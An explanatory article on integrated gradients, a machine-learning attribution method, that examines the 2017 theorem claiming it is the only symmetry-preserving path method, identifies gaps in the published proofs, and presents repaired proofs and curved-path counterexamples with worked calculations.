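# The claim that integrated gradients is the only path attribution method that preserves symmetry

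## How credit is assigned along a path, and what symmetry requires

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a machine learning model's output. It gives each part of an input, such as each pixel in a photograph, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They supported it with a theorem that, among all methods that add up a model's derivatives along a path, only IG always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. Other researchers have since published counterexamples to this theorem.

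### Attribution and the baseline

Here, a model is a function F that turns a list of numbers into a single number. In an image classifier, the list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the output might be the score for "dog". An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input variable, saying how much each variable contributed to the output. Developers use attributions to find faults, among other things. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions in a chemistry model despite being bonded to different atoms, and traced this to an error in the network's design.

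A contribution only makes sense relative to some alternative. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they usually have in mind what would have happened without it. Attribution methods of this kind similarly compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents absence. The usual baseline is an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text models. Alternatives such as the average of the data or a blurred copy of the image can lead to different attributions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, among which they list the baseline and the path.

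The baseline is p = (p₁, p₂) and the input is q = (q₁, q₂). The task is to divide the difference F(q) − F(p) between the two variables.

### Adding up derivatives along a path

The partial derivative ∂F/∂x₁ at a point is the rate at which F changes when x₁ changes slightly and x₂ stays fixed. If F is linear, say F = 3x₁ + 5x₂, the two partial derivatives are 3 and 5 everywhere, so the obvious division gives 3(q₁ − p₁) to x₁ and 5(q₂ − p₂) to x₂.

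For most functions the derivatives vary from place to place, so attributions based on a single point can be badly wrong. Suppose F = x₁·x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), so that F rises by 1. At the input both derivatives equal 1, and the recipe for linear functions would assign 1 to each variable, or 2 in total. At the baseline both derivatives are 0, and it would assign nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives an example of the same problem in business accounts. A firm's spending on an imported good, the product of quantity, price and exchange rate, rises by 86, while the derivatives at the end point account for 130.5. Neural networks add a further difficulty because their output often levels off. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0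 and an input of 2, the derivative at the input is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise.

The remedy is to make the change in many small steps and to read the derivatives afresh at each one. A path γ(t) = (γ₁(t), γ₂(t)) describes the journey: it starts at the baseline when t = 0 and arrives at the input when t = 1. During a short step x₁ moves by a small amount dγ₁, and this changes F by about ∂F/∂x₁ · dγ₁. The movement of x₂ changes F by about ∂F/∂x₂ · dγ₂. Credit each variable with its own part of every step, add up the parts, and the result is the path integral

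A₁ = ∫ ∂F/∂x₁ dγ₁ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x₁(γ(t)) · γ₁′(t) dt,

where γ₁′(t) is the speed at which the first coordinate moves. The formula for A₂ is the same with 2 in place of 1. A path method is an attribution method that works in this way, integrating the model's partial derivatives along one path from baseline to input.

Integrated gradients is the path method whose path is always the straight line, γ(t) = p + t(q − p). On this path coordinate i moves at the constant speed qᵢ − pᵢ, which can come out in front of the integral:

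IGᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(p + t(q − p)) dt.

IG multiplies the distance a variable has moved by the average of its derivative along the line. For the function that levels off, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. On a real network, a sum over points along the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral.

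The formula is older than its use on neural networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG is the Aumann-Shapley rule, which economists use to divide a joint cost among the parties who share it. There, F is the total cost, the variables are the parties' demands, the baseline is zero demand, and the attributions are the cost shares.

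### What every path has in common

Suppose that F is smooth, meaning that its partial derivatives exist and vary continuously. The chain rule of calculus then gives the rate at which F changes along any path:

dF(γ(t))/dt = ∂F/∂x₁ · γ₁′(t) + ∂F/∂x₂ · γ₂′(t).

Integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. The left side becomes F(q) − F(p), and the right side becomes A₁ + A₂. This property is completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Nothing in the argument depends on the shape of the path, so completeness holds for curved paths as much as for straight ones and cannot help anyone to choose between them. (Functions with kinks, which many neural networks contain, need more care.)

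Every path method has two other properties. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The dummy axiom (an axiom, in this literature, is a property one may demand of a method) requires zero attribution for any variable that F does not depend on.

The speed of travel along the path doesn't affect the attributions either. Covering a stretch twice as fast doubles γ₁′(t) but halves the time spent there, and the two effects cancel. Math Insight's *Line integrals are independent of parametrization* explains this with two particles moving along a coil. For F = x₁·x₂, the paths (t, t) and (t², t²) both follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first at a constant speed and the second slowly at first, then faster. The integral for x₁ is ∫ t dt on the first path and ∫ t² · 2t dt on the second, and both equal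 1/2. "The straight line" therefore refers to the route, regardless of the speed along it. Direction does matter, because travelling from input to baseline reverses the sign of every attribution.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of how to share credit along a given path from the question of which path to take. The paper proves that, for a fixed smooth path and a sufficiently rich class of functions, the path integral is the only way to share credit that satisfies a short list of axioms. On this account, only the choice of path remains open.

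### Three paths, three answers

The choice of path can completely change the attributions. For F = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the partial derivatives are ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂F/∂x₂ = x₁, so the attributions are A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁ and A₂ = ∫ x₁ dx₂, with both integrals taken along the path.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: (t, t) | ∫ t dt = 1/2 | ∫ t dt = 1/2 |
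| Curve: (t, t²) | ∫ t² dt = 1/3 | ∫ t · 2t dt = 2/3 |
| Two legs: along the bottom to (1, 0), then straight up | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, as completeness requires. On the two-leg path, x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is still zero, so the product stays at zero and x₁ gets no credit. Then x₂ rises with x₁ already at 1 and gets all the credit. The curve (t, t²) also gives x₂ more credit, though not all of it, because x₂ does most of its rising late, when x₁ is large and each increase in x₂ adds more to the product.

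Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show how to read such attributions off a drawing. The path runs through the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical. The area under the path, ∫ x₂ dx₁, is the attribution to x₁, and the area above it, ∫ x₁ dx₂, is the attribution to x₂. The diagonal makes the two areas equal, while a path that runs below the diagonal shifts credit from x₁ to x₂.

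All three paths are monotone, meaning that no coordinate reverses direction, though one may rise while the other falls. Paths that turn back can produce strange results. For example, a path that goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), up to (2, 1), and then back to (1, 1) gives x₂ a credit of 2 and x₁ a credit of −1, even though x₁ ends higher than it began and raising it never lowers the product along the path.

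The 2017 paper doesn't make clear whether it meant to exclude such paths. It describes paths that interpolate "monotonically", but its formal definition requires only a smooth path, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. They take monotone paths to be the intended ones, partly because the paper relies on a cost-sharing result from Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, which considers only monotone paths. They also read "smooth" as "piecewise smooth". Otherwise the definition would exclude paths with corners, including one that the 2017 paper illustrates.

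### What symmetry requires

Two variables are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the function's output, with any other variables held fixed. For a function of two variables, this means F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₂, x₁) for all x₁ and x₂. The variables are symmetric in x₁·x₂ and x₁ + x₂, but not in x₁²·x₂.

Symmetry in this sense depends only on the function. Two variables are tied if they have equal values in the baseline (p₁ = p₂) and in the input (q₁ = q₂). With a black image as the baseline, any two pixels of equal brightness in the photograph are tied.

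Sundararajan and colleagues call a method symmetry-preserving if "the symmetric variables receive identical attributions" whenever those variables have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Their example is a logistic model, which applies an S-shaped function to the sum x₁ + x₂. If both variables go from 0 to 1, a symmetry-preserving method must credit them equally. This requirement is hard to fault, because the two variables play the same role in the model and have equal values at both ends of the path.

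Both halves of the condition are needed. For F = x₁²·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the variables are tied but not symmetric. IG gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, which seems reasonable because x₁ enters the product twice. For F = x₁ + x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the variables are symmetric but not tied. IG gives 1 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, and it would be absurd to give them equal shares.

The function x₁·x₂ is symmetric in its two variables, and they have equal values at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each must receive 1/2. Of the three paths in the table, the diagonal gives this result, but the curve and the two-leg path do not. The diagonal would also give equal credit for any other smooth symmetric function, because the two coordinates are equal all along it, and a symmetric function has equal partial derivatives wherever its coordinates are equal.

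A bent path can still give equal credit for one particular symmetric function. For example, the path that runs from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0), up to (1/2, 1), and across to (1, 1) divides the unit square into two equal areas, so x₁ and x₂ each get 1/2 for the function x₁·x₂. But for x₁²·x₂², which is also symmetric, x₁ gets 3/4 and x₂ gets 1/4. The path therefore doesn't preserve symmetry, which requires equal credit for every symmetric function whenever x₁ = x₂ at both endpoints.

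### One path, or a path for every pair of points

Most of these examples use the same two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but a usable method has to handle every input and every baseline that someone may want to compare it with. A single path joins only one pair of points, so a path method is defined by a path rule, which supplies a path for every pair.

The 2017 paper writes γ for the path from the baseline to the input, which makes it easy to miss that γ changes when either of them does. The earlier paper by Sun and Sundararajan attaches both end points to the symbol as subscripts, which makes it clear that a method corresponds to a family of paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise define a path function of the input, the baseline and the time t.

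"Join the two points by a straight line" is a path rule, the one that defines IG. "Move x₁ all the way first, then x₂" is another. Sun and Sundararajan also describe a general recipe: choose one path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as a template and stretch it to fit whichever two points come up. With the curve (t, t²) as the template, the path from p to q is

γ(t) = (p₁ + (q₁ − p₁)t, p₂ + (q₂ − p₂)t²).

Rules of this sort use the same shape of path between every pair of points, up to stretching, but the definition of a path rule does not require this. A rule that joins one pair of points by a straight line and a neighbouring pair by a curve still defines a path method, which satisfies completeness and linearity like the others.

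Preserving symmetry is a property of a whole method, but the condition applies only where variables are tied. With two variables, that means both points lie on the line x₁ = x₂, as (0, 0) and (1, 1) do but (0, 0) and (1, 3) do not. Specifying a pair of points in the plane takes four numbers, and specifying a tied pair takes only two, so tied pairs are a small part of the cases a method has to cover. For all other pairs, as Lerma and Lucas observe, the condition does not require the path to be straight.

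The statement that only the straight line preserves symmetry can thus mean two things. It may mean that, between two points where the variables are equal, the diagonal is the only path that gives them equal credit for every symmetric function. Or it may mean that the only path rule that satisfies the condition is the one that draws a straight line between every two points, whether or not the variables are equal there. The uniqueness of IG as a method depends on the second claim, and a proof that deals only with points where the variables are equal does not establish it.

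## The case for the straight line: the 2017 theorem and what its proof establishes

Sundararajan and colleagues made the second, stronger claim in their Theorem 1: "Integrated gradients is the unique path method that is symmetry-preserving." Their argument supports only the weaker claim, about points where the variables are equal, and it needed repairs even for that.

### Why they turned to axioms

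There are no known correct attributions to check a method's output against. If a method highlights the background of a photograph, you can't tell from the highlighted picture whether the method is at fault or the model really relies on the background.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The partial derivatives at the input were largest for pixels to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. The classifier evidently did not need those pixels, so the derivatives were a poor guide to which pixels mattered.

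Their broader experiments were harder to interpret. Following a procedure by Samek and colleagues, they ranked the pixels in each of 150 images by importance and blacked out the top 5,000, about a tenth of the image, 100 at a time. The score fell further when the pixels were ranked by IG than when they were ranked by the derivatives at the input. But a photograph full of black dots is unlike the training data, and the score might fall for that reason alone.

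They also measured how much of the attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 100 images. IG put a larger share inside the boxes on 82 of the images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. But pixels outside the box can also be useful to a classifier. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, IG also highlighted the leaf, which may have helped the classifier to recognise the insect. Finally, they inspected many attributions by eye, and admitted that this was open to cherry-picking.

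In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no test they could think of could separate errors caused by altering the data, by a faulty model and by a faulty attribution method. Axioms avoid this problem because a proof that a method has some property holds whether the model is good or bad, and it requires no altered data. However, axioms protect only against errors in the method and can't show whether the model itself has learned something wrong.

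The 2016 experiments also had no bearing on the choice of path, because they compared IG with the derivatives at the input and not with methods that follow other paths from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues supported the straight line by speculating that brightening a picture steadily from black activates the network's units one after another, and so explores the events that lead to the final score. Many other paths from black to the finished picture would do that too, so they needed a different kind of argument for preferring the straight line.

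Experiments since 2017 have not settled which attribution method is most faithful to the model. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks still lead to incompatible conclusions.

### From axioms to a single path

The 2017 argument starts from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one variable and produce different outputs, that variable must receive a nonzero attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ.

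Both axioms exclude methods that people were using. The derivative at the input violates sensitivity whenever the output has levelled off. DeepLift, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function of two variables in different ways. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), DeepLift assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. IG assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

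Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that IG is not the only method that satisfies these two axioms, so they narrowed the field in two steps. They first argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom. They based this on Friedman's cost-sharing result, though later critics disputed this use of it. They then argued that the straight line is the "canonical" path because no path is simpler to define and because it preserves symmetry. Theorem 1 is based on the second reason.

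Inputs that play equal roles in a model should get equal credit, as a loan decision illustrates. Suppose a bank scores applicants on the sum of their salary and rental income. The score is 0 up to a total of 1,400 a month, climbs to 1 as the total goes from 1,400 to 1,600, and stays there. An applicant receives 1,000 from each source, and the baseline is no income at all. If a path raises salary first, the score stays at 0 until rent starts to rise, so rent gets all the credit. The opposite order gives it all to salary. Nothing in the model or the applicant's finances favours either answer, so it would be misleading to tell the applicant that rent decided the score. The straight line raises both incomes together and gives each half the credit.

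The theorem matters because symmetry is a mild condition that few people would want to give up. If the theorem is true, then for every path rule other than the straight line there is a model, baseline and input for which two interchangeable variables receive unequal credit. Anyone who designs a curved path would have to defend that unequal credit or give up the design. However, the theorem covers only single-path methods, and averages of paths can also preserve symmetry.

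In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still write that, under the assumptions of the 2017 paper, symmetry preservation and related axioms single out the straight line.

### A bend that the product does not detect

To prove the theorem, one has to take an arbitrary path that is not straight and find a symmetric function for which it gives unequal credit. For the curve (t, t²) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the product x₁·x₂ is enough, since the credits are 1/3 and 2/3. The product does not expose every bend, though, as the path through (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1) has already shown. A smooth example is the S-shaped curve

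γ(t) = (t, 3t² − 2t³).

It runs below the diagonal until t = 1/2, crosses it at the point (1/2, 1/2), and runs above it from there to (1, 1). For F = x₁·x₂ the credits are

A₁ = ∫₀¹ (3t² − 2t³) dt = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2,

A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · (6t − 6t²) dt = 2 − 3/2 = 1/2.

In the first half of the path, x₂ lags behind x₁ and receives more attribution, because it rises while x₁ is already higher. The roles reverse in the second half, so the two surpluses cancel and the bent path passes the symmetry test.

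To avoid this, the 2017 proof uses a function that changes only while the path is on one side of the diagonal. A surplus from the other side then cannot cancel the one being examined.

### The proof, line by line

The proof, in an appendix to the paper, is by contradiction. Sundararajan and colleagues suppose that a path method whose path is not the straight line preserves symmetry.

1. "Without loss of generality", they write, at some time t₀ two coordinates of the path differ. Let γᵢ be the larger and γⱼ the smaller.
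2. Take the longest open interval of time (t₁, t₂) around t₀ during which γᵢ stays above γⱼ. At each end of the interval the two coordinates are equal. Let a be their common value at t₁, and b their common value at t₂.
3. Define a test function f. It is 0 where the smaller of xᵢ and xⱼ is at most a. It is (b − a)² where the larger of them is at least b. Everywhere else it is (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a).
4. Take the point with all coordinates 0 as the baseline and the point with all coordinates 1 as the input. The variables xᵢ and xⱼ are symmetric in f, so they should receive equal credit.
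5. Outside the interval, f is constant along the path, and neither variable earns anything. Inside it, the integrand for xᵢ is γⱼ − a and the integrand for xⱼ is γᵢ − a.
6. Since γᵢ is larger than γⱼ throughout the interval, xⱼ ends up with more credit than xᵢ. This contradicts step 4, so the path must have been the straight line.

On the S-shaped curve, γ₂ is ahead at t₀ = 3/4. The interval runs from t = 1/2 to t = 1, with a = 1/2 and b = 1. The test function is sensitive only to the second half of the curve, where x₁ has a surplus, so x₂'s surplus from the first half is not counted.

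The idea is sound, but several of the lines do not hold as written.

### Where the proof breaks down

Step 3 does not define a function, because it gives f two different values at some points. Lerma and Lucas point to the region where one variable is at most a and the other is at least b. There, the smaller variable makes f equal to 0, and the larger one makes it equal to (b − a)².

The test function also jumps. With a = 0 and b = 1, neither special case applies at (0.99, 0.2), so f is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. At (1, 0.2), the larger variable has reached b, so f is 1.

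A jump matters because a path integral adds up derivatives, which do not capture jumps. On the first leg of the two-leg path through (1, 0), the smaller variable is 0, so f is 0. On the second leg, the larger variable is 1, so f is 1 as soon as the path leaves the corner. The derivative along each leg is zero apart from the jump, so both variables get zero credit even though f rises from 0 to 1. This violates completeness, and the variables pass the test for equal credit on a path that is about as far from the diagonal as a monotone path can get.

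Step 5 omits a factor, the speed at which each variable moves. The correct integrands are (γⱼ − a) · γᵢ′ for xᵢ and (γᵢ − a) · γⱼ′ for xⱼ, and the second is not always larger. For example, on the path (t, t − t² + t³), x₁ is ahead of x₂ the whole way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so by step 5, x₂ should receive credit faster at every moment. But if the function is x₁·x₂, then at t = 1/4 x₁ receives credit at a rate of 13/64 and x₂ at only 11/64, because x₂ is moving slowly at that point. Over the whole path, x₂ receives more credit, 7/12 compared with 5/12 for x₁. The conclusion of step 6 is therefore true in this case, but it does not follow from a moment-by-moment comparison.

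Step 5 also depends on the path being monotone, which the formal definition in the 2017 paper does not require. If both coordinates only rise, then before t₁ both are at most a, after t₂ both are at least b, and f is constant outside the interval. A path that turns back can re-enter the region where f varies, and the coordinates can receive more attribution there.

This is more than an oversight in the wording, because without monotonicity the theorem is false even for tied variables. Let a path run from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the curve (t, t²), return to (0, 0) along the diagonal, and go out again along the mirror image of the curve, (t², t). For x₁·x₂, the credit to x₁ is 1/3 − 1/2 + 2/3 = 1/2, and the credit to x₂ is 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/2. The same happens for any smooth symmetric function. Swapping the axes turns one curve into the other and leaves the function unchanged, so whatever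 x₁ earns on the first curve x₂ earns on the second, and the other way round. The two outward journeys together give each variable the whole rise in F, and the return along the diagonal takes away half of it. Each variable ends with exactly half, on a path that spends most of its time off the diagonal. (The corners do not disqualify it. If the path slows to a halt at each turning point, its coordinates are smooth functions of time.)

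The most important gap is in the opening words of step 1, "without loss of generality", because the case under discussion does not stand for all the others. Step 4 sets the baseline to all zeros and the input to all ones, so all the variables are tied. The straight line between those two points keeps all coordinates equal, and on any other path two of them differ at some point.

The reasoning fails between other points. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) is (t, 3t), and its coordinates differ for every t > 0, so a difference between coordinates does not show that a path bends. The interval in step 2 opens at t = 0 and never closes, so neither the value b nor the test function exists.

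The construction also works for some curves between these points. On (t, 3t²), x₁ is larger than x₂ until t = 1/3, when both coordinates equal 1/3. A suitable test function then gives x₂ more credit than x₁. This doesn't contradict symmetry preservation, which requires equal credit only when the two variables have equal values at both endpoints, and here they do not.

Dividing x₂ by 3 would make the input (1, 1), so the two variables would be equal, but a function that is symmetric in the original variables is generally not symmetric in the rescaled ones. The product x₁·x₂ remains symmetric, while the sum x₁ + x₂ becomes x₁ + 3x₂, which is not. Carrying a conclusion from one scale to another requires assuming that changes of unit do not affect attributions, and symmetry alone does not imply this.

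### The repaired proof

For tied variables on a monotone path, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gaps with a new test function and a more careful comparison. Their function uses ReLU, the standard building block of neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With a and b as before, the function is

F = ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − a²) − ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − b²) + a².

If the product xᵢxⱼ is below a², both ReLU terms are zero and F equals a². Between a² and b², only the first term is active, and F equals the product. Above b², the product cancels out and F equals b². Swapping xᵢ and xⱼ leaves F unchanged. F is also well defined and continuous. With a = 0 and b = 1, for example, it equals 0.198 at (0.99, 0.2) and 0.2 at (1, 0.2).

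Let both variables go from 0 to 1 along a monotone path. Before t₁ both coordinates are at most a, so their product is at most a² and F sits at its floor. After t₂ both are at least b, and F sits at its ceiling. Only the interval between t₁ and t₂ contributes credit, and there the partial derivatives are ∂F/∂xᵢ = γⱼ and ∂F/∂xⱼ = γᵢ. With the speeds restored, and with all the time integrals running from t₁ to t₂, the comparison is

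Aᵢ = ∫ γⱼ γᵢ′ dt < ∫ γᵢ γᵢ′ dt = (b² − a²)/2 = ∫ γⱼ γⱼ′ dt < ∫ γᵢ γⱼ′ dt = Aⱼ.

The chain compares each variable's attribution with a common benchmark, (b² − a²)/2, which is what either variable would receive if both increased from a to b and stayed equal throughout. The benchmark depends only on a and b, because ∫ γᵢ γᵢ′ dt is the integral of u from a to b, however fast the variable increases. On the actual path, xᵢ increases while xⱼ is below it, so xᵢ receives less than the benchmark, and xⱼ receives more because it increases while xᵢ is above it.

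Both inequalities use monotonicity, because replacing γⱼ with the larger γᵢ increases an integral only if the speed it multiplies is never negative. The inequalities are strict because b is greater than a. If a and b were equal, neither coordinate could move during the interval, so γᵢ could not exceed γⱼ.

On the S-shaped curve, the new function detects the bend that the product missed. With a = 1/2 and b = 1, only the second half of the path counts:

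A₁ = ∫ (3t² − 2t³) dt from 1/2 to 1 = 13/32,

A₂ = ∫ t · (6t − 6t²) dt from 1/2 to 1 = 11/32.

The benchmark is (1 − 1/4)/2 = 12/32. In this interval x₂ is ahead, and its attribution is 1/32 below the benchmark, while the attribution to x₁ is 1/32 above it. A second test function, with a = 0 and b = 1/2, isolates the first half of the path.

| Function on the path (t, 3t² − 2t³) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
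|---|---|---|---|
| Product x₁·x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Product with floor 0 and ceiling 1/4 (first half) | 3/32 | 5/32 | 1/4 |
| Product with floor 1/4 and ceiling 1 (second half) | 13/32 | 11/32 | 3/4 |

The last two rows add up to the first. The surplus of 2/32 for x₂ in the first half cancels the surplus of 2/32 for x₁ in the second, which is why the two variables received equal attributions for the plain product.

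### Slips in the other published versions

In 2021, Lerma and Lucas set out to give a rigorous version of the theorem, and their statement of it is correct. They state that on a strictly monotone smooth path, where every coordinate is always moving, two tied variables receive equal credit for every suitable symmetric function exactly when their coordinates are equal at all times. Their test function has the form g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ), where g is zero, then rises linearly, then stays constant. It avoids the double values of the 2017 function because g is applied to each variable separately.

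Their written proof nevertheless contains three slips. First, it uses u and v both as the endpoints of a time interval and as the values at which g starts and stops rising, although a coordinate need not equal u at time u. Second, it sets the level part of g at v, although the rising part reaches only v − u. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.6, g rises to 0.4 and then jumps to 0.6. Third, like the 2017 proof, it compares the derivatives without the speeds.

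All three are easy to fix by letting g rise from 0 at a to b − a at b and stay constant after that. The chain of inequalities then works as before, with γᵢ − a and γⱼ − a in place of γᵢ and γⱼ and a benchmark of (b − a)²/2. On the second half of the S-shaped curve, the corrected function gives 5/32 to x₁ and 3/32 to x₂, on either side of the benchmark of 4/32.

The June 2023 preprint of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper contains two of the same mistakes: the test function uses times where values belong, and the speed of every coordinate is set to 1. The version published in 2025 corrects both. These mistakes do not cast doubt on the result, since the corrected argument is only a few lines long and easy to check.

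### The theorem for tied variables

Suppose that two variables are tied and that the path from baseline to input is monotone. It is still true that if the path gives the two variables equal credit for every function that is symmetric in them, then their coordinates are equal at every point on the path.

The proof has both variables going from 0 to 1, but this restriction is harmless. If two tied variables both go from p to q, subtracting p from each and dividing by q − p makes them go from 0 to 1. Since both undergo the same change, a symmetric function remains symmetric. The rescaling that failed for the input (1, 3) treated the two variables differently. If p equals q, neither variable can move on a monotone path, so they stay equal.

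When all the variables are tied, they must all move together, so the path has to be the straight line. The 2017 proof addresses this case, and its conclusion is right here. No bent monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both variables equal credit for every symmetric function, even if its bends offset one another.

When only some of the variables are tied, the theorem does not force the whole path to be straight. Lerma and Lucas show that the path must be straight within each group of tied variables, but a group's timing relative to the other variables is not fixed. For instance, the path (t, t, 3t²) from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 3) keeps the first two coordinates equal, as it must, but is not straight. The third variable is not tied to either of the others, so symmetry does not constrain when it moves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write their intermediate result as γᵢ(t) = γⱼ(t) = t, which would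 also fix the timing, but their inequalities show only that γᵢ and γⱼ are equal. This equality is enough to make the path straight when every variable that moves is tied to the rest.

For images, this restriction is substantial, though much weaker than the one Theorem 1 states. The classifier in the 2016 experiments takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each number as one of 256 levels, so with a black baseline they fall into at most 256 groups of tied variables. On a monotone path that preserves symmetry, all the members of a group must stay equal throughout.

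The symmetry condition does not constrain how the groups change relative to one another, so the bright parts of the picture may appear before the dark parts or after them. With a black baseline, the theorem forces the straight line only if all the nonzero pixel values are equal, as in a picture of uniform grey. For nearly every photograph that someone might want to explain, the theorem allows curved paths, so path methods other than IG can also preserve symmetry.

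## The case against: curved paths that also preserve symmetry

According to Theorem 1, a path rule that preserves symmetry must draw a straight line between every two points. One symmetry-preserving rule with a path that isn't straight is enough to refute this, and such rules are easy to construct. With two variables, any rule that follows the diagonal between points whose two coordinates are equal preserves symmetry, whatever the shape of its paths between other pairs of points.

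One crude rule follows the diagonal when x₁ and x₂ are equal at both the baseline and the input, and otherwise changes x₁ the whole way first and then x₂. For F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), x₁ gets no credit because it rises while x₂ is still zero, and x₂ gets credit for the entire rise of 1/2. The two variables are interchangeable in the model, so x₂ gets more credit only because it is listed second. The rule still preserves symmetry as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, because their definition does not require equal credit when the input values differ, as 1 and 1/2 do here.

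Some published counterexamples use one formula for all pairs of points, which avoids the possible objection that this one just combines two rules.

### A formula that bends only between untied points

Lerma and Lucas add a bend to the straight line. Let D = (p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)², which is zero when the variables are tied and positive otherwise. Their path from p to q is

γ₁(t) = p₁ + t(q₁ − p₁) + t(t − 1) · D · s₁,

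γ₂(t) = p₂ + t(q₂ − p₂) + t(t − 1) · D · s₂,

where sᵢ is 1 if xᵢ has to rise, −1 if it has to fall, and 0 if it stays where it is. The first two terms on each line describe the straight path, and the third is the bend. Since t(t − 1) is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, the path still starts at the baseline and ends at the input. In between, t(t − 1) is negative, which holds each coordinate back. Between tied points D is zero, so the bend vanishes and the path is the diagonal. Between most other points the path curves.

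From (0, 0) to (1, 1/2), D is 1/4 and the path is ((3t + t²)/4, (t + t²)/4). At t = 1/2 it has reached (7/16, 3/16), while the straight line would be at (8/16, 4/16). Both coordinates are 1/16 behind, but x₂ has a shorter way to go, so in proportion it is further behind. It does more of its rising late, when x₁ is larger, and earns more credit. For F = x₁·x₂,

A₁ = ∫₀¹ (t + t²)/4 · (3 + 2t)/4 dt = 11/48,

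A₂ = ∫₀¹ (3t + t²)/4 · (1 + 2t)/4 dt = 13/48.

IG gives 1/4, or 12/48, to each variable. The difference is small, but any difference at all contradicts a claim of uniqueness.

Lerma and Lucas included the signs s₁ and s₂ to make the paths monotone, and they inferred that the theorem fails even for monotone paths. However, the signs do not always make the path monotone. For the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), D is 4 and the first coordinate is t + 4t(t − 1) = 4t² − 3t. This coordinate falls from 0 to −0.5 at t = 1/4 before it rises to 1.

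In general, coordinate i starts moving towards its final value at speed |qᵢ − pᵢ| − D. If D is larger than |qᵢ − pᵢ|, this speed is negative and the coordinate starts in the wrong direction. This also happens with pixels whose brightness lies between 0 and 1. If two pixels start at 0 (black) and end at 1 and 0.1, then D is 0.81, and at t = 1/2 the darker pixel has a brightness of about −0.15, which is impossible in a real image.

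The bend is too large in these cases, but it is easy to shrink. If m is the shorter of the two distances |q₁ − p₁| and |q₂ − p₂|, D can be replaced with m·D/(1 + D), which never exceeds m, so no coordinate turns back. It is still zero between tied points. From (0, 0) to (1, 3) it equals 4/5, and the path becomes (0.2t + 0.8t², 2.2t + 0.8t²), which is curved and rises throughout. The inference was correct, although the original formula did not support it.

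### Power paths

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample that is monotone without any repair:

γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + (qᵢ − pᵢ) · t^((qᵢ − pᵢ)²).

Any positive power of t rises from 0 to 1 as t does, so each coordinate moves from its baseline value to its input value without turning back. The exponent is the square of the distance between those two values. Tied variables have the same distance and thus the same exponent, so they stay equal along the whole path, as the theorem for tied variables requires. If two variables have different distances, their exponents differ and the path curves.

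From (0, 0) to (1, 1/2), the exponents are 1 and 1/4, and the path is (t, t^(1/4)/2). Here x₂ moves early. By t = 1/16 it is halfway to its final value, while x₁ has covered only a sixteenth of its distance. (The fourth root is infinitely steep at t = 0, but the speed of travel does not affect the attributions, and the same route written as (s⁴, s/2) is smooth.)

For a photograph with a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.1 has the exponent 0.01, so it reaches more than 95 percent of its final brightness by t = 0.01. A pixel of brightness 1 has reached only 1 percent by then. The dark parts of the picture therefore appear almost immediately and the bright parts later, while pixels with the same final brightness stay equally bright along the whole path.

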